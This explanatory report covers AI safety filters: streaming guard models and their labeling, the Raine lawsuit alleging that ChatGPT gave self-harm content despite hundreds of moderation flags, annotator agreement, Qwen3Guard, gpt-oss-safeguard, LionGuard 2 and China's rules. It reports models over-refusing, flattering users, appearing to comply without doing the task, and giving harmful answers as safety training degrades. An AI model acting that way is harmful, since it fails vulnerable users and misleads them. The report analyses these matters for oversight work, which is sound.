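To produce the training labels, the Qwen Team cut each harmful answer off after every token and had several language models continue it. If its ordinary guard model flagged at least 85% of the continuations, the token became a candidate. "You should shoot her", after a question about contacting a colleague, would probably fail this test, since most continuations would be about messages. Another language model then checked whether the text up to the candidate token, without the rest of the answer, was already unsafe. This second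 test is necessary because a model may continue an innocent opening in a harmful way. The team labeled the first token that passed both tests, and everything after it, as harmful.

StreamGuard, the filter in *Predict, Don't React*, keeps the continuations and drops the boundary. It learns to predict where an unfinished answer is heading. At each point t in a training answer, the target is the average harmfulness of M possible continuations:

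target(t) = [h(1) + h(2) + … + h(M)] / M

Each h is a score between 0 and 1. The main version used 16 continuations, four from each of four models. If two of the 16 continuations of "You should shoot her" scored 1 and the rest scored 0, the target would be 0.125. After a promise of instructions for a bomb, the target would be high before the first instruction appeared, although a boundary method might still count the answer as safe. Generating so many continuations takes a lot of compute, but the team found that labeling only every fourth or eighth token after the opening worked almost as well. The scores came from Qwen3Guard, so StreamGuard inherits that model's definition of harmful content.

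These labels mark stretches of text rather than one model's tokens, so engineers can reuse them for models that divide text differently. With these labels, a version built on Google's small Gemma 3 1B missed 3.5% of harmful answers in the paper's streaming test, fewer than the much larger main version.

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, use no token labels at all. They argue that a guard model built for complete answers must already register signs of harm as it reads, so engineers only need to find those signs. They use a sparse autoencoder, a model that breaks activations down into a large number of features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable concept. For each feature, they record its highest value in every answer of a labelled collection and calculate

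score = (mean in harmful answers − mean in harmless answers) / (sum of the two standard deviations)

A feature that averages 4 in harmful answers and 1 in harmless ones, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5, scores 2. The method keeps the highest-scoring features, typically 32. While a model is writing, NExT-Guard multiplies each feature's current value by its score, adds up the results and stops the answer if the total passes a threshold. Like Anthropic's probe, it uses activations, but it takes them from the guard model rather than the model writing the answer. The method still needs labels for complete answers, which are much easier to get. Fang and colleagues call it training-free because public autoencoders exist for some open models, but they describe training one on Qwen3Guard for their experiments.

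### How soon the filters act

The largest SCM reached a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless answers) of 97.5 out of 100. It stopped harmful answers after reading 18% of their tokens on average, and stopped about half of these answers within the first 10%. Harmful words in FineHarm are spread fairly evenly from beginning to end, so the 18% figure doesn't show how long after the first harmful word the monitor acted, or whether it acted before there was one.

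Early stops may depend heavily on the prompt. Li and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter model trained on complete answers and applied it to unfinished ones. It caught 98.4% of the harmful answers but also stopped 37% of the harmless ones. A filter that ignored the answers and stopped every reply to a harmful prompt would perform almost the same on FineHarm. It would catch 98.8% of the harmful answers, because only 160 of the 12,837 followed a harmless prompt, and it would stop 37.5% of the harmless ones. The match could be a coincidence, but a model that has read three words of an answer has little information beyond the question. SCM did far better, wrongly stopping 2.3% of harmless answers.

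Fang and colleagues measured timing more directly by having people mark the harmful tokens in 300 answers and comparing these marks with the point at which each filter first acted. SCM and the 8-billion-parameter Stream Qwen3Guard often acted before anything harmful had appeared, which Fang and colleagues attribute to overreacting to single keywords. NExT-Guard's stops were closer to the human marks. A filter that reacts to keywords may also act on answers that would have stayed harmless, though acting early is no loss when an answer does turn harmful.

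The results for Stream Qwen3Guard and StreamGuard come from a shared test of 813 harmful answers, in which people had marked the first harmful sentence. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the first token that Stream Qwen3Guard flagged fell within that sentence in about 86% of cases. A second set of 569 answers included the model's written reasoning, which is longer and messier. There the filter caught the harm within 128 tokens in about 67% of cases. *Predict, Don't React* counts a stop as on time if it comes by the end of the marked sentence:

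| Filter (8 billion parameters) | On time | Late | Missed | False positives on a separate test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Stream Qwen3Guard, strict setting | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |

StreamGuard missed about 24 fewer of the 813 answers, with no more false positives, so forecasting seems to help a little. But the test is a weak measure of timing because it counts stops that come too early as on time, and in 91% of the answers the marked sentence was the first one. A filter that stopped every answer at the first word would get a perfect score, and only the separate test of harmless answers would reveal the problem. Neither test shows much about how a filter handles an answer that turns harmful on its second page.

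NExT-Guard averaged an F1 of 84.3 on three tests of answers, against 77.0 for the best competing streaming filter, but the entire lead came from one test, where it scored 88.8 and that filter scored 63.7. It was 3.4 points behind on one of the other tests and 0.2 ahead on the other. On three tests of prompts it led by 6.4 points, but Fang and colleagues seem to have run Qwen3Guard at its looser setting there, because their figures are close to the ones the Qwen Team published for that setting. The Qwen Team's figures for the strict setting of its 4-billion-parameter streaming model average 90.7 on the same prompt tests, against NExT-Guard's 90.8.

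None of these tests involved attackers who could adapt to the filter. The false-positive rates are also high for a commercial product. At a rate of 2.3%, SCM would interrupt about one harmless answer in 44, whereas Anthropic's final system would have refused 0.05% of real traffic. StreamGuard's 4.5% was measured on answers chosen because they resemble harmful ones, so its rate on everyday requests should be lower.

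### Flags without a stop

All four filters produce a score, but even a perfect filter only keeps records unless other software acts on its scores. The Qwen Team connected its filter to a system that rolls back the answer when the filter flags a problem, then intervenes in what the model writes next.

The best-known allegation of this kind concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with confidence above 50% and 23 with confidence above 90%. It also alleges that flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, and that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation. Fortune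 (2025) gave the same total of 377 the day after the Raines sued, but it was reporting on their lawsuit, so this isn't independent confirmation.

If the counts are right, a high threshold doesn't explain the lack of action, since even a threshold of 90% would have left 23 flags. A single flag is weak evidence, but hundreds on one account are much stronger. At one false alarm per 2,000 acceptable messages, the rate of the hypothetical filter described earlier, 377 false alarms would take about 750,000 messages. Even at 650 messages a day, a level Adam Raine allegedly passed near the end, that would take more than three years. Errors do cluster (a novelist writing about suicide could collect hundreds of flags), but a total this high would surely justify having a person look at the account.

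A system that scores messages one at a time can't make this inference, and it can miss something that the conversation history would make obvious. The Raines allege that the last image their son uploaded, on the day he died, scored 0% for self-harm risk. They say OpenAI could analyse whole conversations for signs of a crisis and had the power to intervene, but chose not to use it.

The plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI deliberately told the model to keep talking. According to the complaint, the company's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests until May 2024. New guidelines then told it to give users a space "to feel heard and understood" and not to "change or quit the conversation", while also not encouraging self-harm. In February 2025, OpenAI allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care instead.

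The Raines argue in their complaint that OpenAI could have stopped these conversations in the same way that ChatGPT blocks requests for copyrighted text. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because in their example ChatGPT only refuses a request to reproduce a book, and the user can carry on talking afterwards. Refusing to discuss suicide methods is a different measure from ending a conversation, and is much easier to justify.

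### OpenAI's reply and what has changed

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports on a court filing from that November, in which OpenAI called the death a tragedy but said that ChatGPT had not caused it. OpenAI said that the chatbot had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about recurring suicidal thoughts and other risk factors going back several years before he first used it.

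The reply and the count of flags can both be accurate, because a chatbot could recommend help a hundred times and still give dangerous answers in between. Fortune described the lawsuit's account in roughly those terms, with crisis resources appearing sometimes but often not. The earlier risk factors bear on whether a stop would have saved him, which is harder to answer than whether OpenAI had grounds for one. The flags are evidence only about OpenAI's grounds.

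OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post, published on the day the Raines sued and quoted in the complaint, that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line at the first mention of suicide, then, many messages later, give an answer that breaks the rules.

The complaint cites test results that fit this description. GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine used, scored 100% on self-harm instructions in single-prompt tests, but 73.5% in the multi-turn tests OpenAI used for its successor, GPT-5. The longer tests may also have contained harder requests, so length might not explain the whole drop. Both scores measure the model's trained refusals. There is no reason to expect the same decline in a separate classifier that scores each message on its own, and the alleged flags became more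 frequent as the conversations went on. An external stop would therefore be most useful in long conversations, where the model's own training is least reliable.

OpenAI changed its testing method, among other things. It said GPT-5 had made significant progress in reducing sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and avoiding emotional reliance, Fortune reported. eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* describes further safeguards, including prompts to take a break during long sessions. OpenAI was also considering one-click contact with emergency services, friends or family, and a network of licensed professionals available through ChatGPT. Most of these measures are meant to involve another person, and none automatically ends a conversation. OpenAI's newer monitor for GPT-6 Astra can end a session, but it checks for unauthorised actions, not for a user in crisis.

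On December 1, 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* described families still trying to establish whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. The Raines had filed their case in the same city. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put the number of coordinated suits at 33. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on a single day that October, with many claims resembling those Meta had recently settled.

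### Does ending the conversation help?

According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), the Raines' lawsuit asks a court to order OpenAI to verify users' ages, give parents controls and automatically end conversations about suicide or self-harm methods.

The argument for ending a conversation is strongest when the model has started to give dangerous answers. Every further message is another chance for it to do so, and a model whose safeguards have already failed is unreliable at deciding whether to continue. Ending the conversation abruptly might also reduce a user's dependence on the chatbot. The complaint describes a boy who was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT by March and had called it his "primary lifeline".

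That last detail is also a reason not to end the conversation. If a person in crisis believes that nobody else is listening, being cut off may feel like another rejection. They may open a new chat, or move to a chatbot with weaker safeguards and no record of the earlier warnings. False alarms would mainly affect people who are grieving, recovering or worried about a friend, all of whom have good reasons to talk about suicide. OpenAI's instruction not to quit the conversation makes sense as an attempt to avoid abandoning such users, even if it went badly wrong in this case.

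The Raines' demand applies only to discussion of methods, not to the whole subject. A company could take a narrower step and block any answer about methods while letting the user keep talking about how they feel. But the user would still be in the same long conversation with the same model, whose safety training may be growing less effective. Moving the user to a new conversation could restore the safeguards, provided that the system carried the warning over. Otherwise the new conversation would start with no sign that anything was wrong.

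Handing the conversation to a trained person, or at least putting the user in touch with a crisis line (988 in the United States), seems better than either stopping abruptly or carrying on as before. But someone would have to read very private messages, and eWeek noted the privacy problem with letting moderators review chats for signs of distress. With many false alarms, they would read the messages of a lot of people who were in no danger. Waiting for repeated flags before involving a person would reduce that intrusion but reach some people later. A higher k involves the same tradeoff for a single answer. How many flags to wait for depends on what people do after a chatbot stops, refers them or keeps talking, and tests on fixed sets of answers can't measure that.

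## How guard models define harmful content

StreamGuard learned what counts as harmful from Qwen3Guard's scores, and Qwen3Guard learned it from labels that Alibaba's Qwen Team produced under its own policy. A company can enforce such a policy only if independent readers applying it to the same text usually choose the same label. If two trained reviewers can't agree on whether a joke is "demeaning", a classifier trained on their labels will learn a mixture of both views, and a user whose joke the filter blocks won't know which rule it broke.

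However, a rule that readers apply consistently isn't necessarily a good one. Any two readers would get the same results from a list of banned words, but such lists are crude.

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives practical advice on writing policies for a guard model, most of which would also help human reviewers. It recommends defining key terms, listing both what is allowed and what isn't, and adding four to six short examples from near the boundary. It also recommends avoiding words like "generally" and "usually", specifying which rule takes precedence when rules conflict, and sending unclear cases to a person. In the guide's sample policy on spam, "HeLLo CLICK here FAST" is acceptable because it is merely badly formatted, while "Buy gold rings here!" is spam. But the policy defines spam partly as "low-value" promotion, and reviewers could easily disagree about value.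 Hate speech and political misinformation require far more judgements of this kind.

### Measuring agreement

Researchers usually test a definition by having two people label the same items. The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which they agree, but this is misleading when harmful content is rare. Two annotators who each flagged 1% of items at random would agree about 98% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

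kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For example, if two annotators each flag 20 of the same 100 answers and agree on 80 of the labels, kappa is about 0.38.

| | Second annotator flags | Second annotator passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator flags | 10 | 10 | 20 |
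| First annotator passes | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

If each flagged 20% of the answers at random, they would both flag 4% (0.2 × 0.2) and both pass 64% (0.8 × 0.8), so they would agree on 68% by chance.

kappa = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

Most of the 80% agreement comes from answers that neither annotator flagged. When the first annotator flags an answer, the second flags it only half the time. If each had flagged 50 of the 100 answers and they had still agreed on 80, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.6.

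Kappa can also understate agreement. In *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic language models, two annotators identified the variety of Arabic in each answer. They agreed 98% of the time, but kappa was only 0.419 because nearly all the answers were in Modern Standard Arabic, which made chance agreement very high. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside kappa for this reason.

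### How much people agree about harm

The same two annotators agreed on whether an answer was safe in 1,236 of 1,440 cases (86%), with a kappa of 0.714. A third person settled the rest. The finished dataset has one label per answer, so the disputed cases look as clear as the others.

Agreement also depends on the subject. *IndicSafe* (2026), which tests models in South Asian languages, compared GPT-4o's safety labels with those of human annotators on a 5% sample. Kappa was 0.71 for harmful instructions, 0.61 for political manipulation, 0.61 for gender and caste discrimination, and 0.56 for deliberately tricky prompts. The differences are modest and some may be noise, but the order makes sense, because people can check whether instructions would work but have to judge motives and fairness to call something manipulation.

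*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of social media content about US elections, reports much lower figures. Annotators agreed about hate speech 91% of the time on average, but the mean kappa was 0.32. These averages imply that a typical annotator flagged about 7% of the items, and that when one annotator flagged an item as hate speech, another agreed a little more than a third of the time.

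Some disagreement among annotators is related to their backgrounds. Of the study's five labels, "speculation" varied most with background, mainly political ideology. The association was far from decisive, at 0.27 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), but a company that hired annotators with different politics would get a somewhat different filter.

Most datasets can't reveal such patterns, because only a few people rate each item. *DICES Dataset* (2023) describes an exception, in which 123 people in the United States rated the safety of each of 350 chatbot conversations. The organisers aimed for roughly equal numbers in 12 groups defined by age and ethnicity. *GRASP* (2023) uses these ratings and a dataset of about 4,000 raters from 21 countries to measure how strongly disagreement is associated with raters' demographic groups.

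A majority vote would discard this information. Suppose 20 of 100 raters belong to the group that a joke targets, and all 20 call it unsafe while the other 80 call it safe. The majority label is "safe", so a classifier trained on it gets no information about the objection. If a 20% minority were enough to mark a text unsafe, the filter would block the joke, along with anything else that a fifth of raters called unsafe. Kappa measures how much raters agree, so it can't show which rule is fairer.

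Guard models also differ in what they classify as harmful. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) found a kappa of 0.66 between Llama Guard and WildGuard, another open guard model, and 0.47 to 0.48 between the other pairs of automated judges. The judges' results showed broadly the same trends when averaged over many samples, which is good enough for researchers comparing models. But a user gets a single decision, which may depend on which guard model the company installed.

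### Qwen3Guard's third label

Most guard models can only label contested content safe or unsafe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* adds a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or that applications may classify differently.

Qwen3Guard's policy has eight categories of harmful content, plus a ninth for jailbreak attempts in prompts. Some are far easier to apply than others. The personal information category lists concrete things such as ID numbers and medical records, while "Unethical acts" covers injustice, stereotypes, offensive language and anything else immoral, so readers have to judge much of what is immoral themselves. The standard instructions for the main version list the categories by name, without these definitions, so the model's finer distinctions have to come from its training examples.

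There are about 1.19 million of those. Several Qwen models labelled the unlabelled ones by voting, with a small set of human labels as a reference. Few examples were clearly controversial, so the team found more by making models disagree:

1. Divide the training data into halves, A and B.
2. Train two models on A with different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, so that one is strict about borderline content and the other is loose.
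3. Have both models label B, and mark an example as controversial if their labels conflict.
4. Train another strict and loose pair on B, and use it to label A in the same way.

The strict model might label a detailed bar fight in a novel unsafe while the loose model labels it safe, so the scene would be classed as controversial. Both models would flag working instructions for a bomb. Each pair of models labels only the half of the data it didn't train on, so the models can't repeat labels they have memorised. A larger model then helps to correct errors in the labels.

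The technical report contradicts itself about how to make a model strict. It first says that doubling the share of safe examples makes a model more permissive, but later describes the strict model as the one trained on extra safe examples. The first statement is more plausible, because a model trained mostly on safe examples would tend to label unclear cases "safe". The later description probably swaps the two training mixes.

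This method needs few resources, but it finds content near the models' decision boundary, which isn't necessarily content that people disagree about. The method might label obscure slang controversial only because the models interpret it poorly. People in two countries might disagree fiercely about a joke on religion while both models, trained on labels from the same source, flag it with high confidence. The Qwen Team acknowledges that its labels reflect the cultural assumptions of the source datasets and that the model doesn't adapt to regional laws or social norms.

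### The best mode depends on the test

An operator can run Qwen3Guard in strict mode, which treats controversial content as unsafe, or in loose mode, which treats it as safe. The table gives F1 scores for the 4-billion-parameter version.

| Test | What the guard checks | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | Prompts | 90.8 | 76.3 |
| OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | Prompts | 68.3 | 80.7 |
| ToxicChat | Prompts | 69.5 | 82.8 |
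| SafeRLHF | Answers | 69.8 | 64.5 |
| XSTest | Answers | 92.7 | 92.4 |

Strict mode scores 14.5 points higher than loose mode on Aegis, while loose mode scores 12.4 points higher than strict mode on OpenAI's set. The model's ability is the same in both cases. The results differ because the people who labelled Aegis counted much more borderline content as harmful than OpenAI's labellers did.

The two modes usually differ less on answers than on prompts. The Qwen Team suggests that some test builders let borderline prompts through because they expect the model to answer safely, while others would rather block any prompt that carries risk. Test builders don't have to predict the model's behavior when they label an answer that already exists.

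Qwen's headline average for this model on seven English prompt tests is 89.3, but that figure uses the better mode's score on each test. With a single mode, the average is 85.6 for strict and 86.2 for loose, both below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, the best competing model. On answers, however, strict mode alone leads with an average of 83.6, against 79.9 for the best competitor. The two modes are still useful because an operator can choose the one that suits its policy, but without its own labelled examples it may choose badly.

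### A test of political content

Qwen3Guard's policy defines its "Politically Sensitive Topics" category as deliberately creating or spreading "demonstrably untrue" information about governments, history or public figures that could deceive the public or cause social harm. Reviewers could agree more easily on whether a date is wrong than on whether a claim about a government's motives is false, and a filter can't detect whether a falsehood is deliberate. The category's name is also broader than its definition, because true statements can be politically sensitive, and Chinese law restricts some political content on grounds other than falsehood.

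The team built its own Chinese-language test for this category. It includes 4,038 answers, and Qwen labeled exactly half of them harmful. Seven guard models from other developers had F1 scores between about 18 and 47. The three sizes of Qwen3Guard scored 89 to 90 in strict mode and 83 to 85 in loose mode.

A filter that flagged every answer in this test would score 67, with a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%. To score so far below that, the other guard models must have passed most of the answers that Qwen labeled harmful. These models don't seem to treat most of this material as harmful. The Chinese language isn't the main reason for their low scores, since WildGuard scored between 70 and 83 on three other sets of Chinese answers, but 18 on this one.

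Qwen wrote the policy, built the test and trained Qwen3Guard on labels that follow the policy, so the model's high score is hard to interpret as a measure of skill. The score shows that Qwen3Guard can apply Qwen's policy consistently to new examples, which is an achievement given how often people disagree about politics. But the flagged answers aren't necessarily false, and the other models didn't necessarily miss anything dangerous.

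The same home advantage appears in tests unrelated to China. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) introduced both a guard model and a test called AdaptiveSafety. The 4-billion-parameter AdaGuard model was 89.3% accurate on that test, compared with 67.3% for DynaGuard, a rival of the same size. On DynaBench, a test from DynaGuard's creators, DynaGuard scored 74.2% and AdaGuard 71.8%.

Outside annotators, including people who can check historical claims, could label a sample of the political answers using only the written definition. A high kappa between their labels and Qwen's would mean that the test measures something close to skill at detecting political falsehoods, while a low kappa would mean that it mainly measures agreement with Qwen. For now, the test probably shouldn't count towards a guard model's general ranking. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard leads its best competitor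 by an average of 24 points across the four sets of Chinese answers, but by only 10 when the political set is excluded.

### Letting the operator write the policy

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, lets its operator define harm. The operator supplies a written policy and the content to check, and the model reasons about how the policy applies before labeling the content. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), this avoids the retraining that a traditional classifier needs whenever its policy changes. For example, a gaming forum that bans discussion of cheating could add an exception for news reports the same day by editing its policy.

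Llama Guard also takes a written policy, but many guard models have fixed categories and can't adapt to one. When Feng and colleagues gave Qwen3Guard the rules in DynaBench, it found only about 2% of the violations. Those rules include instructions such as "Never use emojis", so the result doesn't measure how well Qwen3Guard detects harm under its own policy.

A guard model that can read any policy may still apply it badly. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which each model received several policies at once and had to label a text correctly under every policy for the text to count as correct. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model was correct on 46.3% of texts and the smaller on 43.6%. GPT-5 Thinking, OpenAI's larger general model, scored 43.2%, and Safety Reasoner, the internal tool on which OpenAI based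 gpt-oss-safeguard, scored 52.2%.

These figures understate accuracy on individual policies, because a model must be right on every policy at once to be counted as correct. For example, with five policies and independent errors, a model that was 86% accurate on each policy would be right on all five only 47% of the time (0.86^5). OpenAI does not say how many policies it used, so the accuracy on a single policy is unknown. On OpenAI's 2022 moderation set, both versions had an F1 score of 82.9, although the policies in that test were also OpenAI's own.

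In an outside test of gpt-oss-safeguard, *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) paired 1,000 conversations with policies of about 16 to 33 rules on average. Each guard had to name exactly the rules that a conversation broke, usually around six. When the rules were independent of each other, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard named the full set correctly in 38.6% of cases. With exceptions and conditions added, this fell to 2.0%. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 54.0% to 35.3%, though it is a much more capable general model.

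In one example, a chatbot breaks a rule by advising a user on using a named person's public posts without making clear that this isn't legal advice. An exception waives the rule because the user is under deadline pressure, but it requires the chatbot to tell the user to stop compiling data until lawyers approve. The guard model has to identify the exception, drop the original violation and then check the new requirement. Models often applied an exception when a phrase seemed to match it, even though other details ruled it out.

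When the researchers asked about one rule at a time and organised the relevant context in advance, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard's score on policies with exceptions rose from 2.0% to 42.3%. The model seems able to apply many exceptions when they appear next to the rule, but not to find them in a long policy. Consistent with this result, OpenAI suggests in its guide that 400 to 600 tokens is the best length for a policy, and warns that adding more policies slightly reduces accuracy.

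Written policies therefore work poorly for value-sensitive content. A fair rule on hateful language needs exceptions for history, fiction, news reporting and people quoting abuse they have received, and every exception makes the policy harder for the model to apply. OpenAI also concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than a model that reasons from a policy. Reasoning also takes a lot of computing power, up to 16% of the total in some of OpenAI's launches.

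### A guard built for Singapore

*LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes the Singapore government's small classifier for local text, in which people mix English, Chinese, Malay and Tamil, often in the same sentence. Government departments can use it to check both prompts and answers.

Four of its six categories have two levels of severity. Hateful content, for instance, ranges from discriminatory remarks to hate speech, and misconduct ranges from "not socially acceptable" to illegal. For each of these categories the classifier estimates two probabilities:

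p1 = probability that the text reaches at least level 1

p2 = probability that the text reaches level 2

Since anything at level 2 also counts as level 1, p2 can never exceed p1. A text with p1 = 0.9 and p2 = 0.2 is probably discriminatory but probably not hate speech, so one service might block it and another allow it. Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label doesn't separate mildly harmful content from content that might be very harmful or not harmful at all.

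To label the training data, the team compared six language models with six people and chose the three models that matched the people best. These three labelled every text, and the team discarded those on which they reached no consensus, because this worked better than a majority vote. Qwen's researchers instead sought out such texts and kept them. Discarding them makes the training data cleaner, but it leaves the classifier with few examples of contested speech, which it still has to score when users write it.

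A version trained only on Singaporean comments had an average F1 of 80.3, compared with 45.3 for one trained only on public English datasets. Adding machine translations of local comments into Malay and Tamil made the results worse, and the team suspects that the translations often lost the offensive meaning.

On the Singlish (Singaporean English) part of the RabakBench test, LionGuard 2 scored 88.1, against 69.6 for the best competitor. The same four researchers created both LionGuard 2 and RabakBench, so the test may favor their filter. In a separate test of 391 cases from native speakers, LionGuard 2 led by 8.3 points in Malay but only 2.4 in Chinese. It scored lower than Google's filter on RabakBench's Tamil section (66.6 against 73.4) and lower than Llama Guard 3 on OpenAI's English set (70.5 against 82.2).

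### Flexibility against accountability

Outsiders can test a fixed definition once and learn something about every service that uses it. If each operator writes its own policy, two services running gpt-oss-safeguard may block quite different things, and testing the model reveals little about either. A fixed definition can also spread to models that other people build. Feng and colleagues built AdaGuard on top of Qwen3Guard, so Qwen3Guard's definition of harm may persist in AdaGuard, even though AdaGuard takes policies written by others.

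The Qwen Team also used Qwen3Guard to train a small chat model, rewarding it only for output that the guard labelled safe. On a test of mostly harmful prompts, the model's refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. When the team rewarded helpfulness and penalised refusals, the refusal rate fell to 5.3%, and two other models still classified most answers as safe. Training can therefore build a filter's definition of harm into a model's behaviour, which an operator can't change by switching the filter to loose mode.

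A written policy makes it much clearer who is responsible, since the operator chose every rule and could show it to a user who complains. This works only if the operator publishes the policy and keeps dated versions. Otherwise the operator can change the rules, and nobody outside will know which ones applied to a particular answer. Osprey, an open-source moderation tool that works with gpt-oss-safeguard, records the policy category and the model's reasons for each decision.

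Those reasons can be unreliable. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can include invented content that doesn't match the policy it was given. LionGuard 2's overall safe-or-unsafe score conflicts with its category scores in about 4% of cases, so the model may flag a text without any category to explain why.

A shared, fixed definition seems better for harms that nearly everyone recognises, such as working instructions for a bomb, because outsiders can test it thoroughly and there is little reason for it to vary. For value-sensitive content, a published policy from the operator is probably better, even if the model applies it less consistently. People will disagree with the policy, but they can see whose judgement it is and argue with it.

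### What companies publish and what users see

Companies' rules are hard to find. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, studied 14 American services that generate text or images, including ChatGPT, Claude and Midjourney. In late 2024 they collected 51 web pages and found moderation rules on 44 of them, scattered across terms of service, help pages and other documents. Only five services had a separate page on acceptable use. The policies listed forbidden content at length but usually gave little detail about how to report a problem or appeal a decision.

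The researchers also analysed Reddit discussions of six services, drawing on more than a thousand posts, according to a University of Chicago summary. Users reported that the filters blocked most requests that were obviously malicious. But novelists complained about losing violent scenes from historical and fantasy stories, and users said that explanations were often generic and appeals could be very slow. One user described being "afraid of triggering arbitrary warnings" and giving up on the tool. People with complaints are more likely to post, so the study can't show how often these errors happen.

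Some users found that identical requests got different results. This can happen even when the output filter is consistent, because a model can write a different answer each time, and the filter may be right to block one and allow another. Users who see only a generic refusal can't tell whether the answers differed or the filter was inconsistent.

Users may sometimes not recognise a refusal, which leaves them unable to appeal against it. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tested models mostly with Wikipedia articles and found that they gave inconsistent reasons for refusing similar content. Newer models such as GPT-5 increasingly seemed to go along with a request without doing what the user had asked.

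Gao and colleagues recommend clearer policies in one place, specific explanations, and more ways for users to report problems and appeal. They also suggest that companies publish lists of banned terms, which is riskier because it would help people evade the filter. Where possible, they favour warnings over blocks. Warnings would suit Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label, because a service could show the answer with a warning instead of treating every contested case as safe or unsafe.

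## China's rules for generative AI services

In China, companies that run public chatbots have less freedom to define harm for themselves. The state sets the main categories of forbidden content, and companies have to show that their services comply. The central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which seven agencies issued in July 2023, require services to uphold the Core Socialist Values, an official list of 12 that includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. Nobody can directly measure whether a chatbot upholds such broad values, so two later technical standards turn them into lists of risks, test questions and pass marks.

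### Duties under the Interim Measures

Article 4 forbids content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, endangers national security, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. It also covers terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity, and false and harmful information. Providers must also prevent discrimination, respect intellectual property, and protect people's privacy, reputation and health, requirements that would be familiar in most countries.

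Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly take measures such as stopping generation, stopping transmission and removing the content. It must also correct the model, for example by further training, and report to the authorities. If users are breaking the law, the provider must report them and take measures against them, ranging from a warning to ending their service. Article 9 makes the provider responsible as the producer of the content, so it can't easily shift blame to the user who wrote the prompt.

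The Measures took effect on August 15, 2023. They apply to services for the public in mainland China, not to research or internal use. A service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment, and its provider must file its algorithm with the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) cites official statistics showing that 238 services completed this filing in 2024. Regulators also have an emergency stop, as they can order a provider to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious.

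In July 2023, the authorities reportedly ordered two AI sites to close for failing to meet legal requirements, according to *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026). From April to July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration ran a campaign against the abuse of AI. According to Pan and Xu, it reported afterwards that companies such as 360 had become more accurate at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content. Amendments that took effect on January 1, 2026 raised the maximum fines under the Cybersecurity Law, one of the laws that set the penalties for violating the Measures.

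### From values to pass marks

The first detailed test was *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), known as TC260-003, from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China followed with a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on November 1, 2025.

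Both documents list the same 31 risks. Eight are violations of the Core Socialist Values, nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as leaking trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights. The last two, gross inaccuracy and unreliable answers that can't help the user, apply to services with higher safety requirements, such as medical advice.

The company then compiles its own keyword library and updates it weekly. The library must have at least 200 keywords for each risk to socialist values and 100 for each kind of discrimination. Those minimums add up to 2,500 of the 10,000 keywords, so the company decides what most of the library covers. It also writes a bank of questions to test the model's answers, with at least 50 questions for each of the same 17 risks and 20 for each of the other 14.

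Two more banks test refusals. One contains questions that the model should refuse. The other contains questions it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender and health. The main numbers are these:

| Requirement | Number in both documents | Status in 2024 | Place in the 2025 standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test answers free of all 31 risks | At least 90% | Binding | Main text |
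| Refusals of forbidden questions | At least 95% | Binding | Reference appendix |
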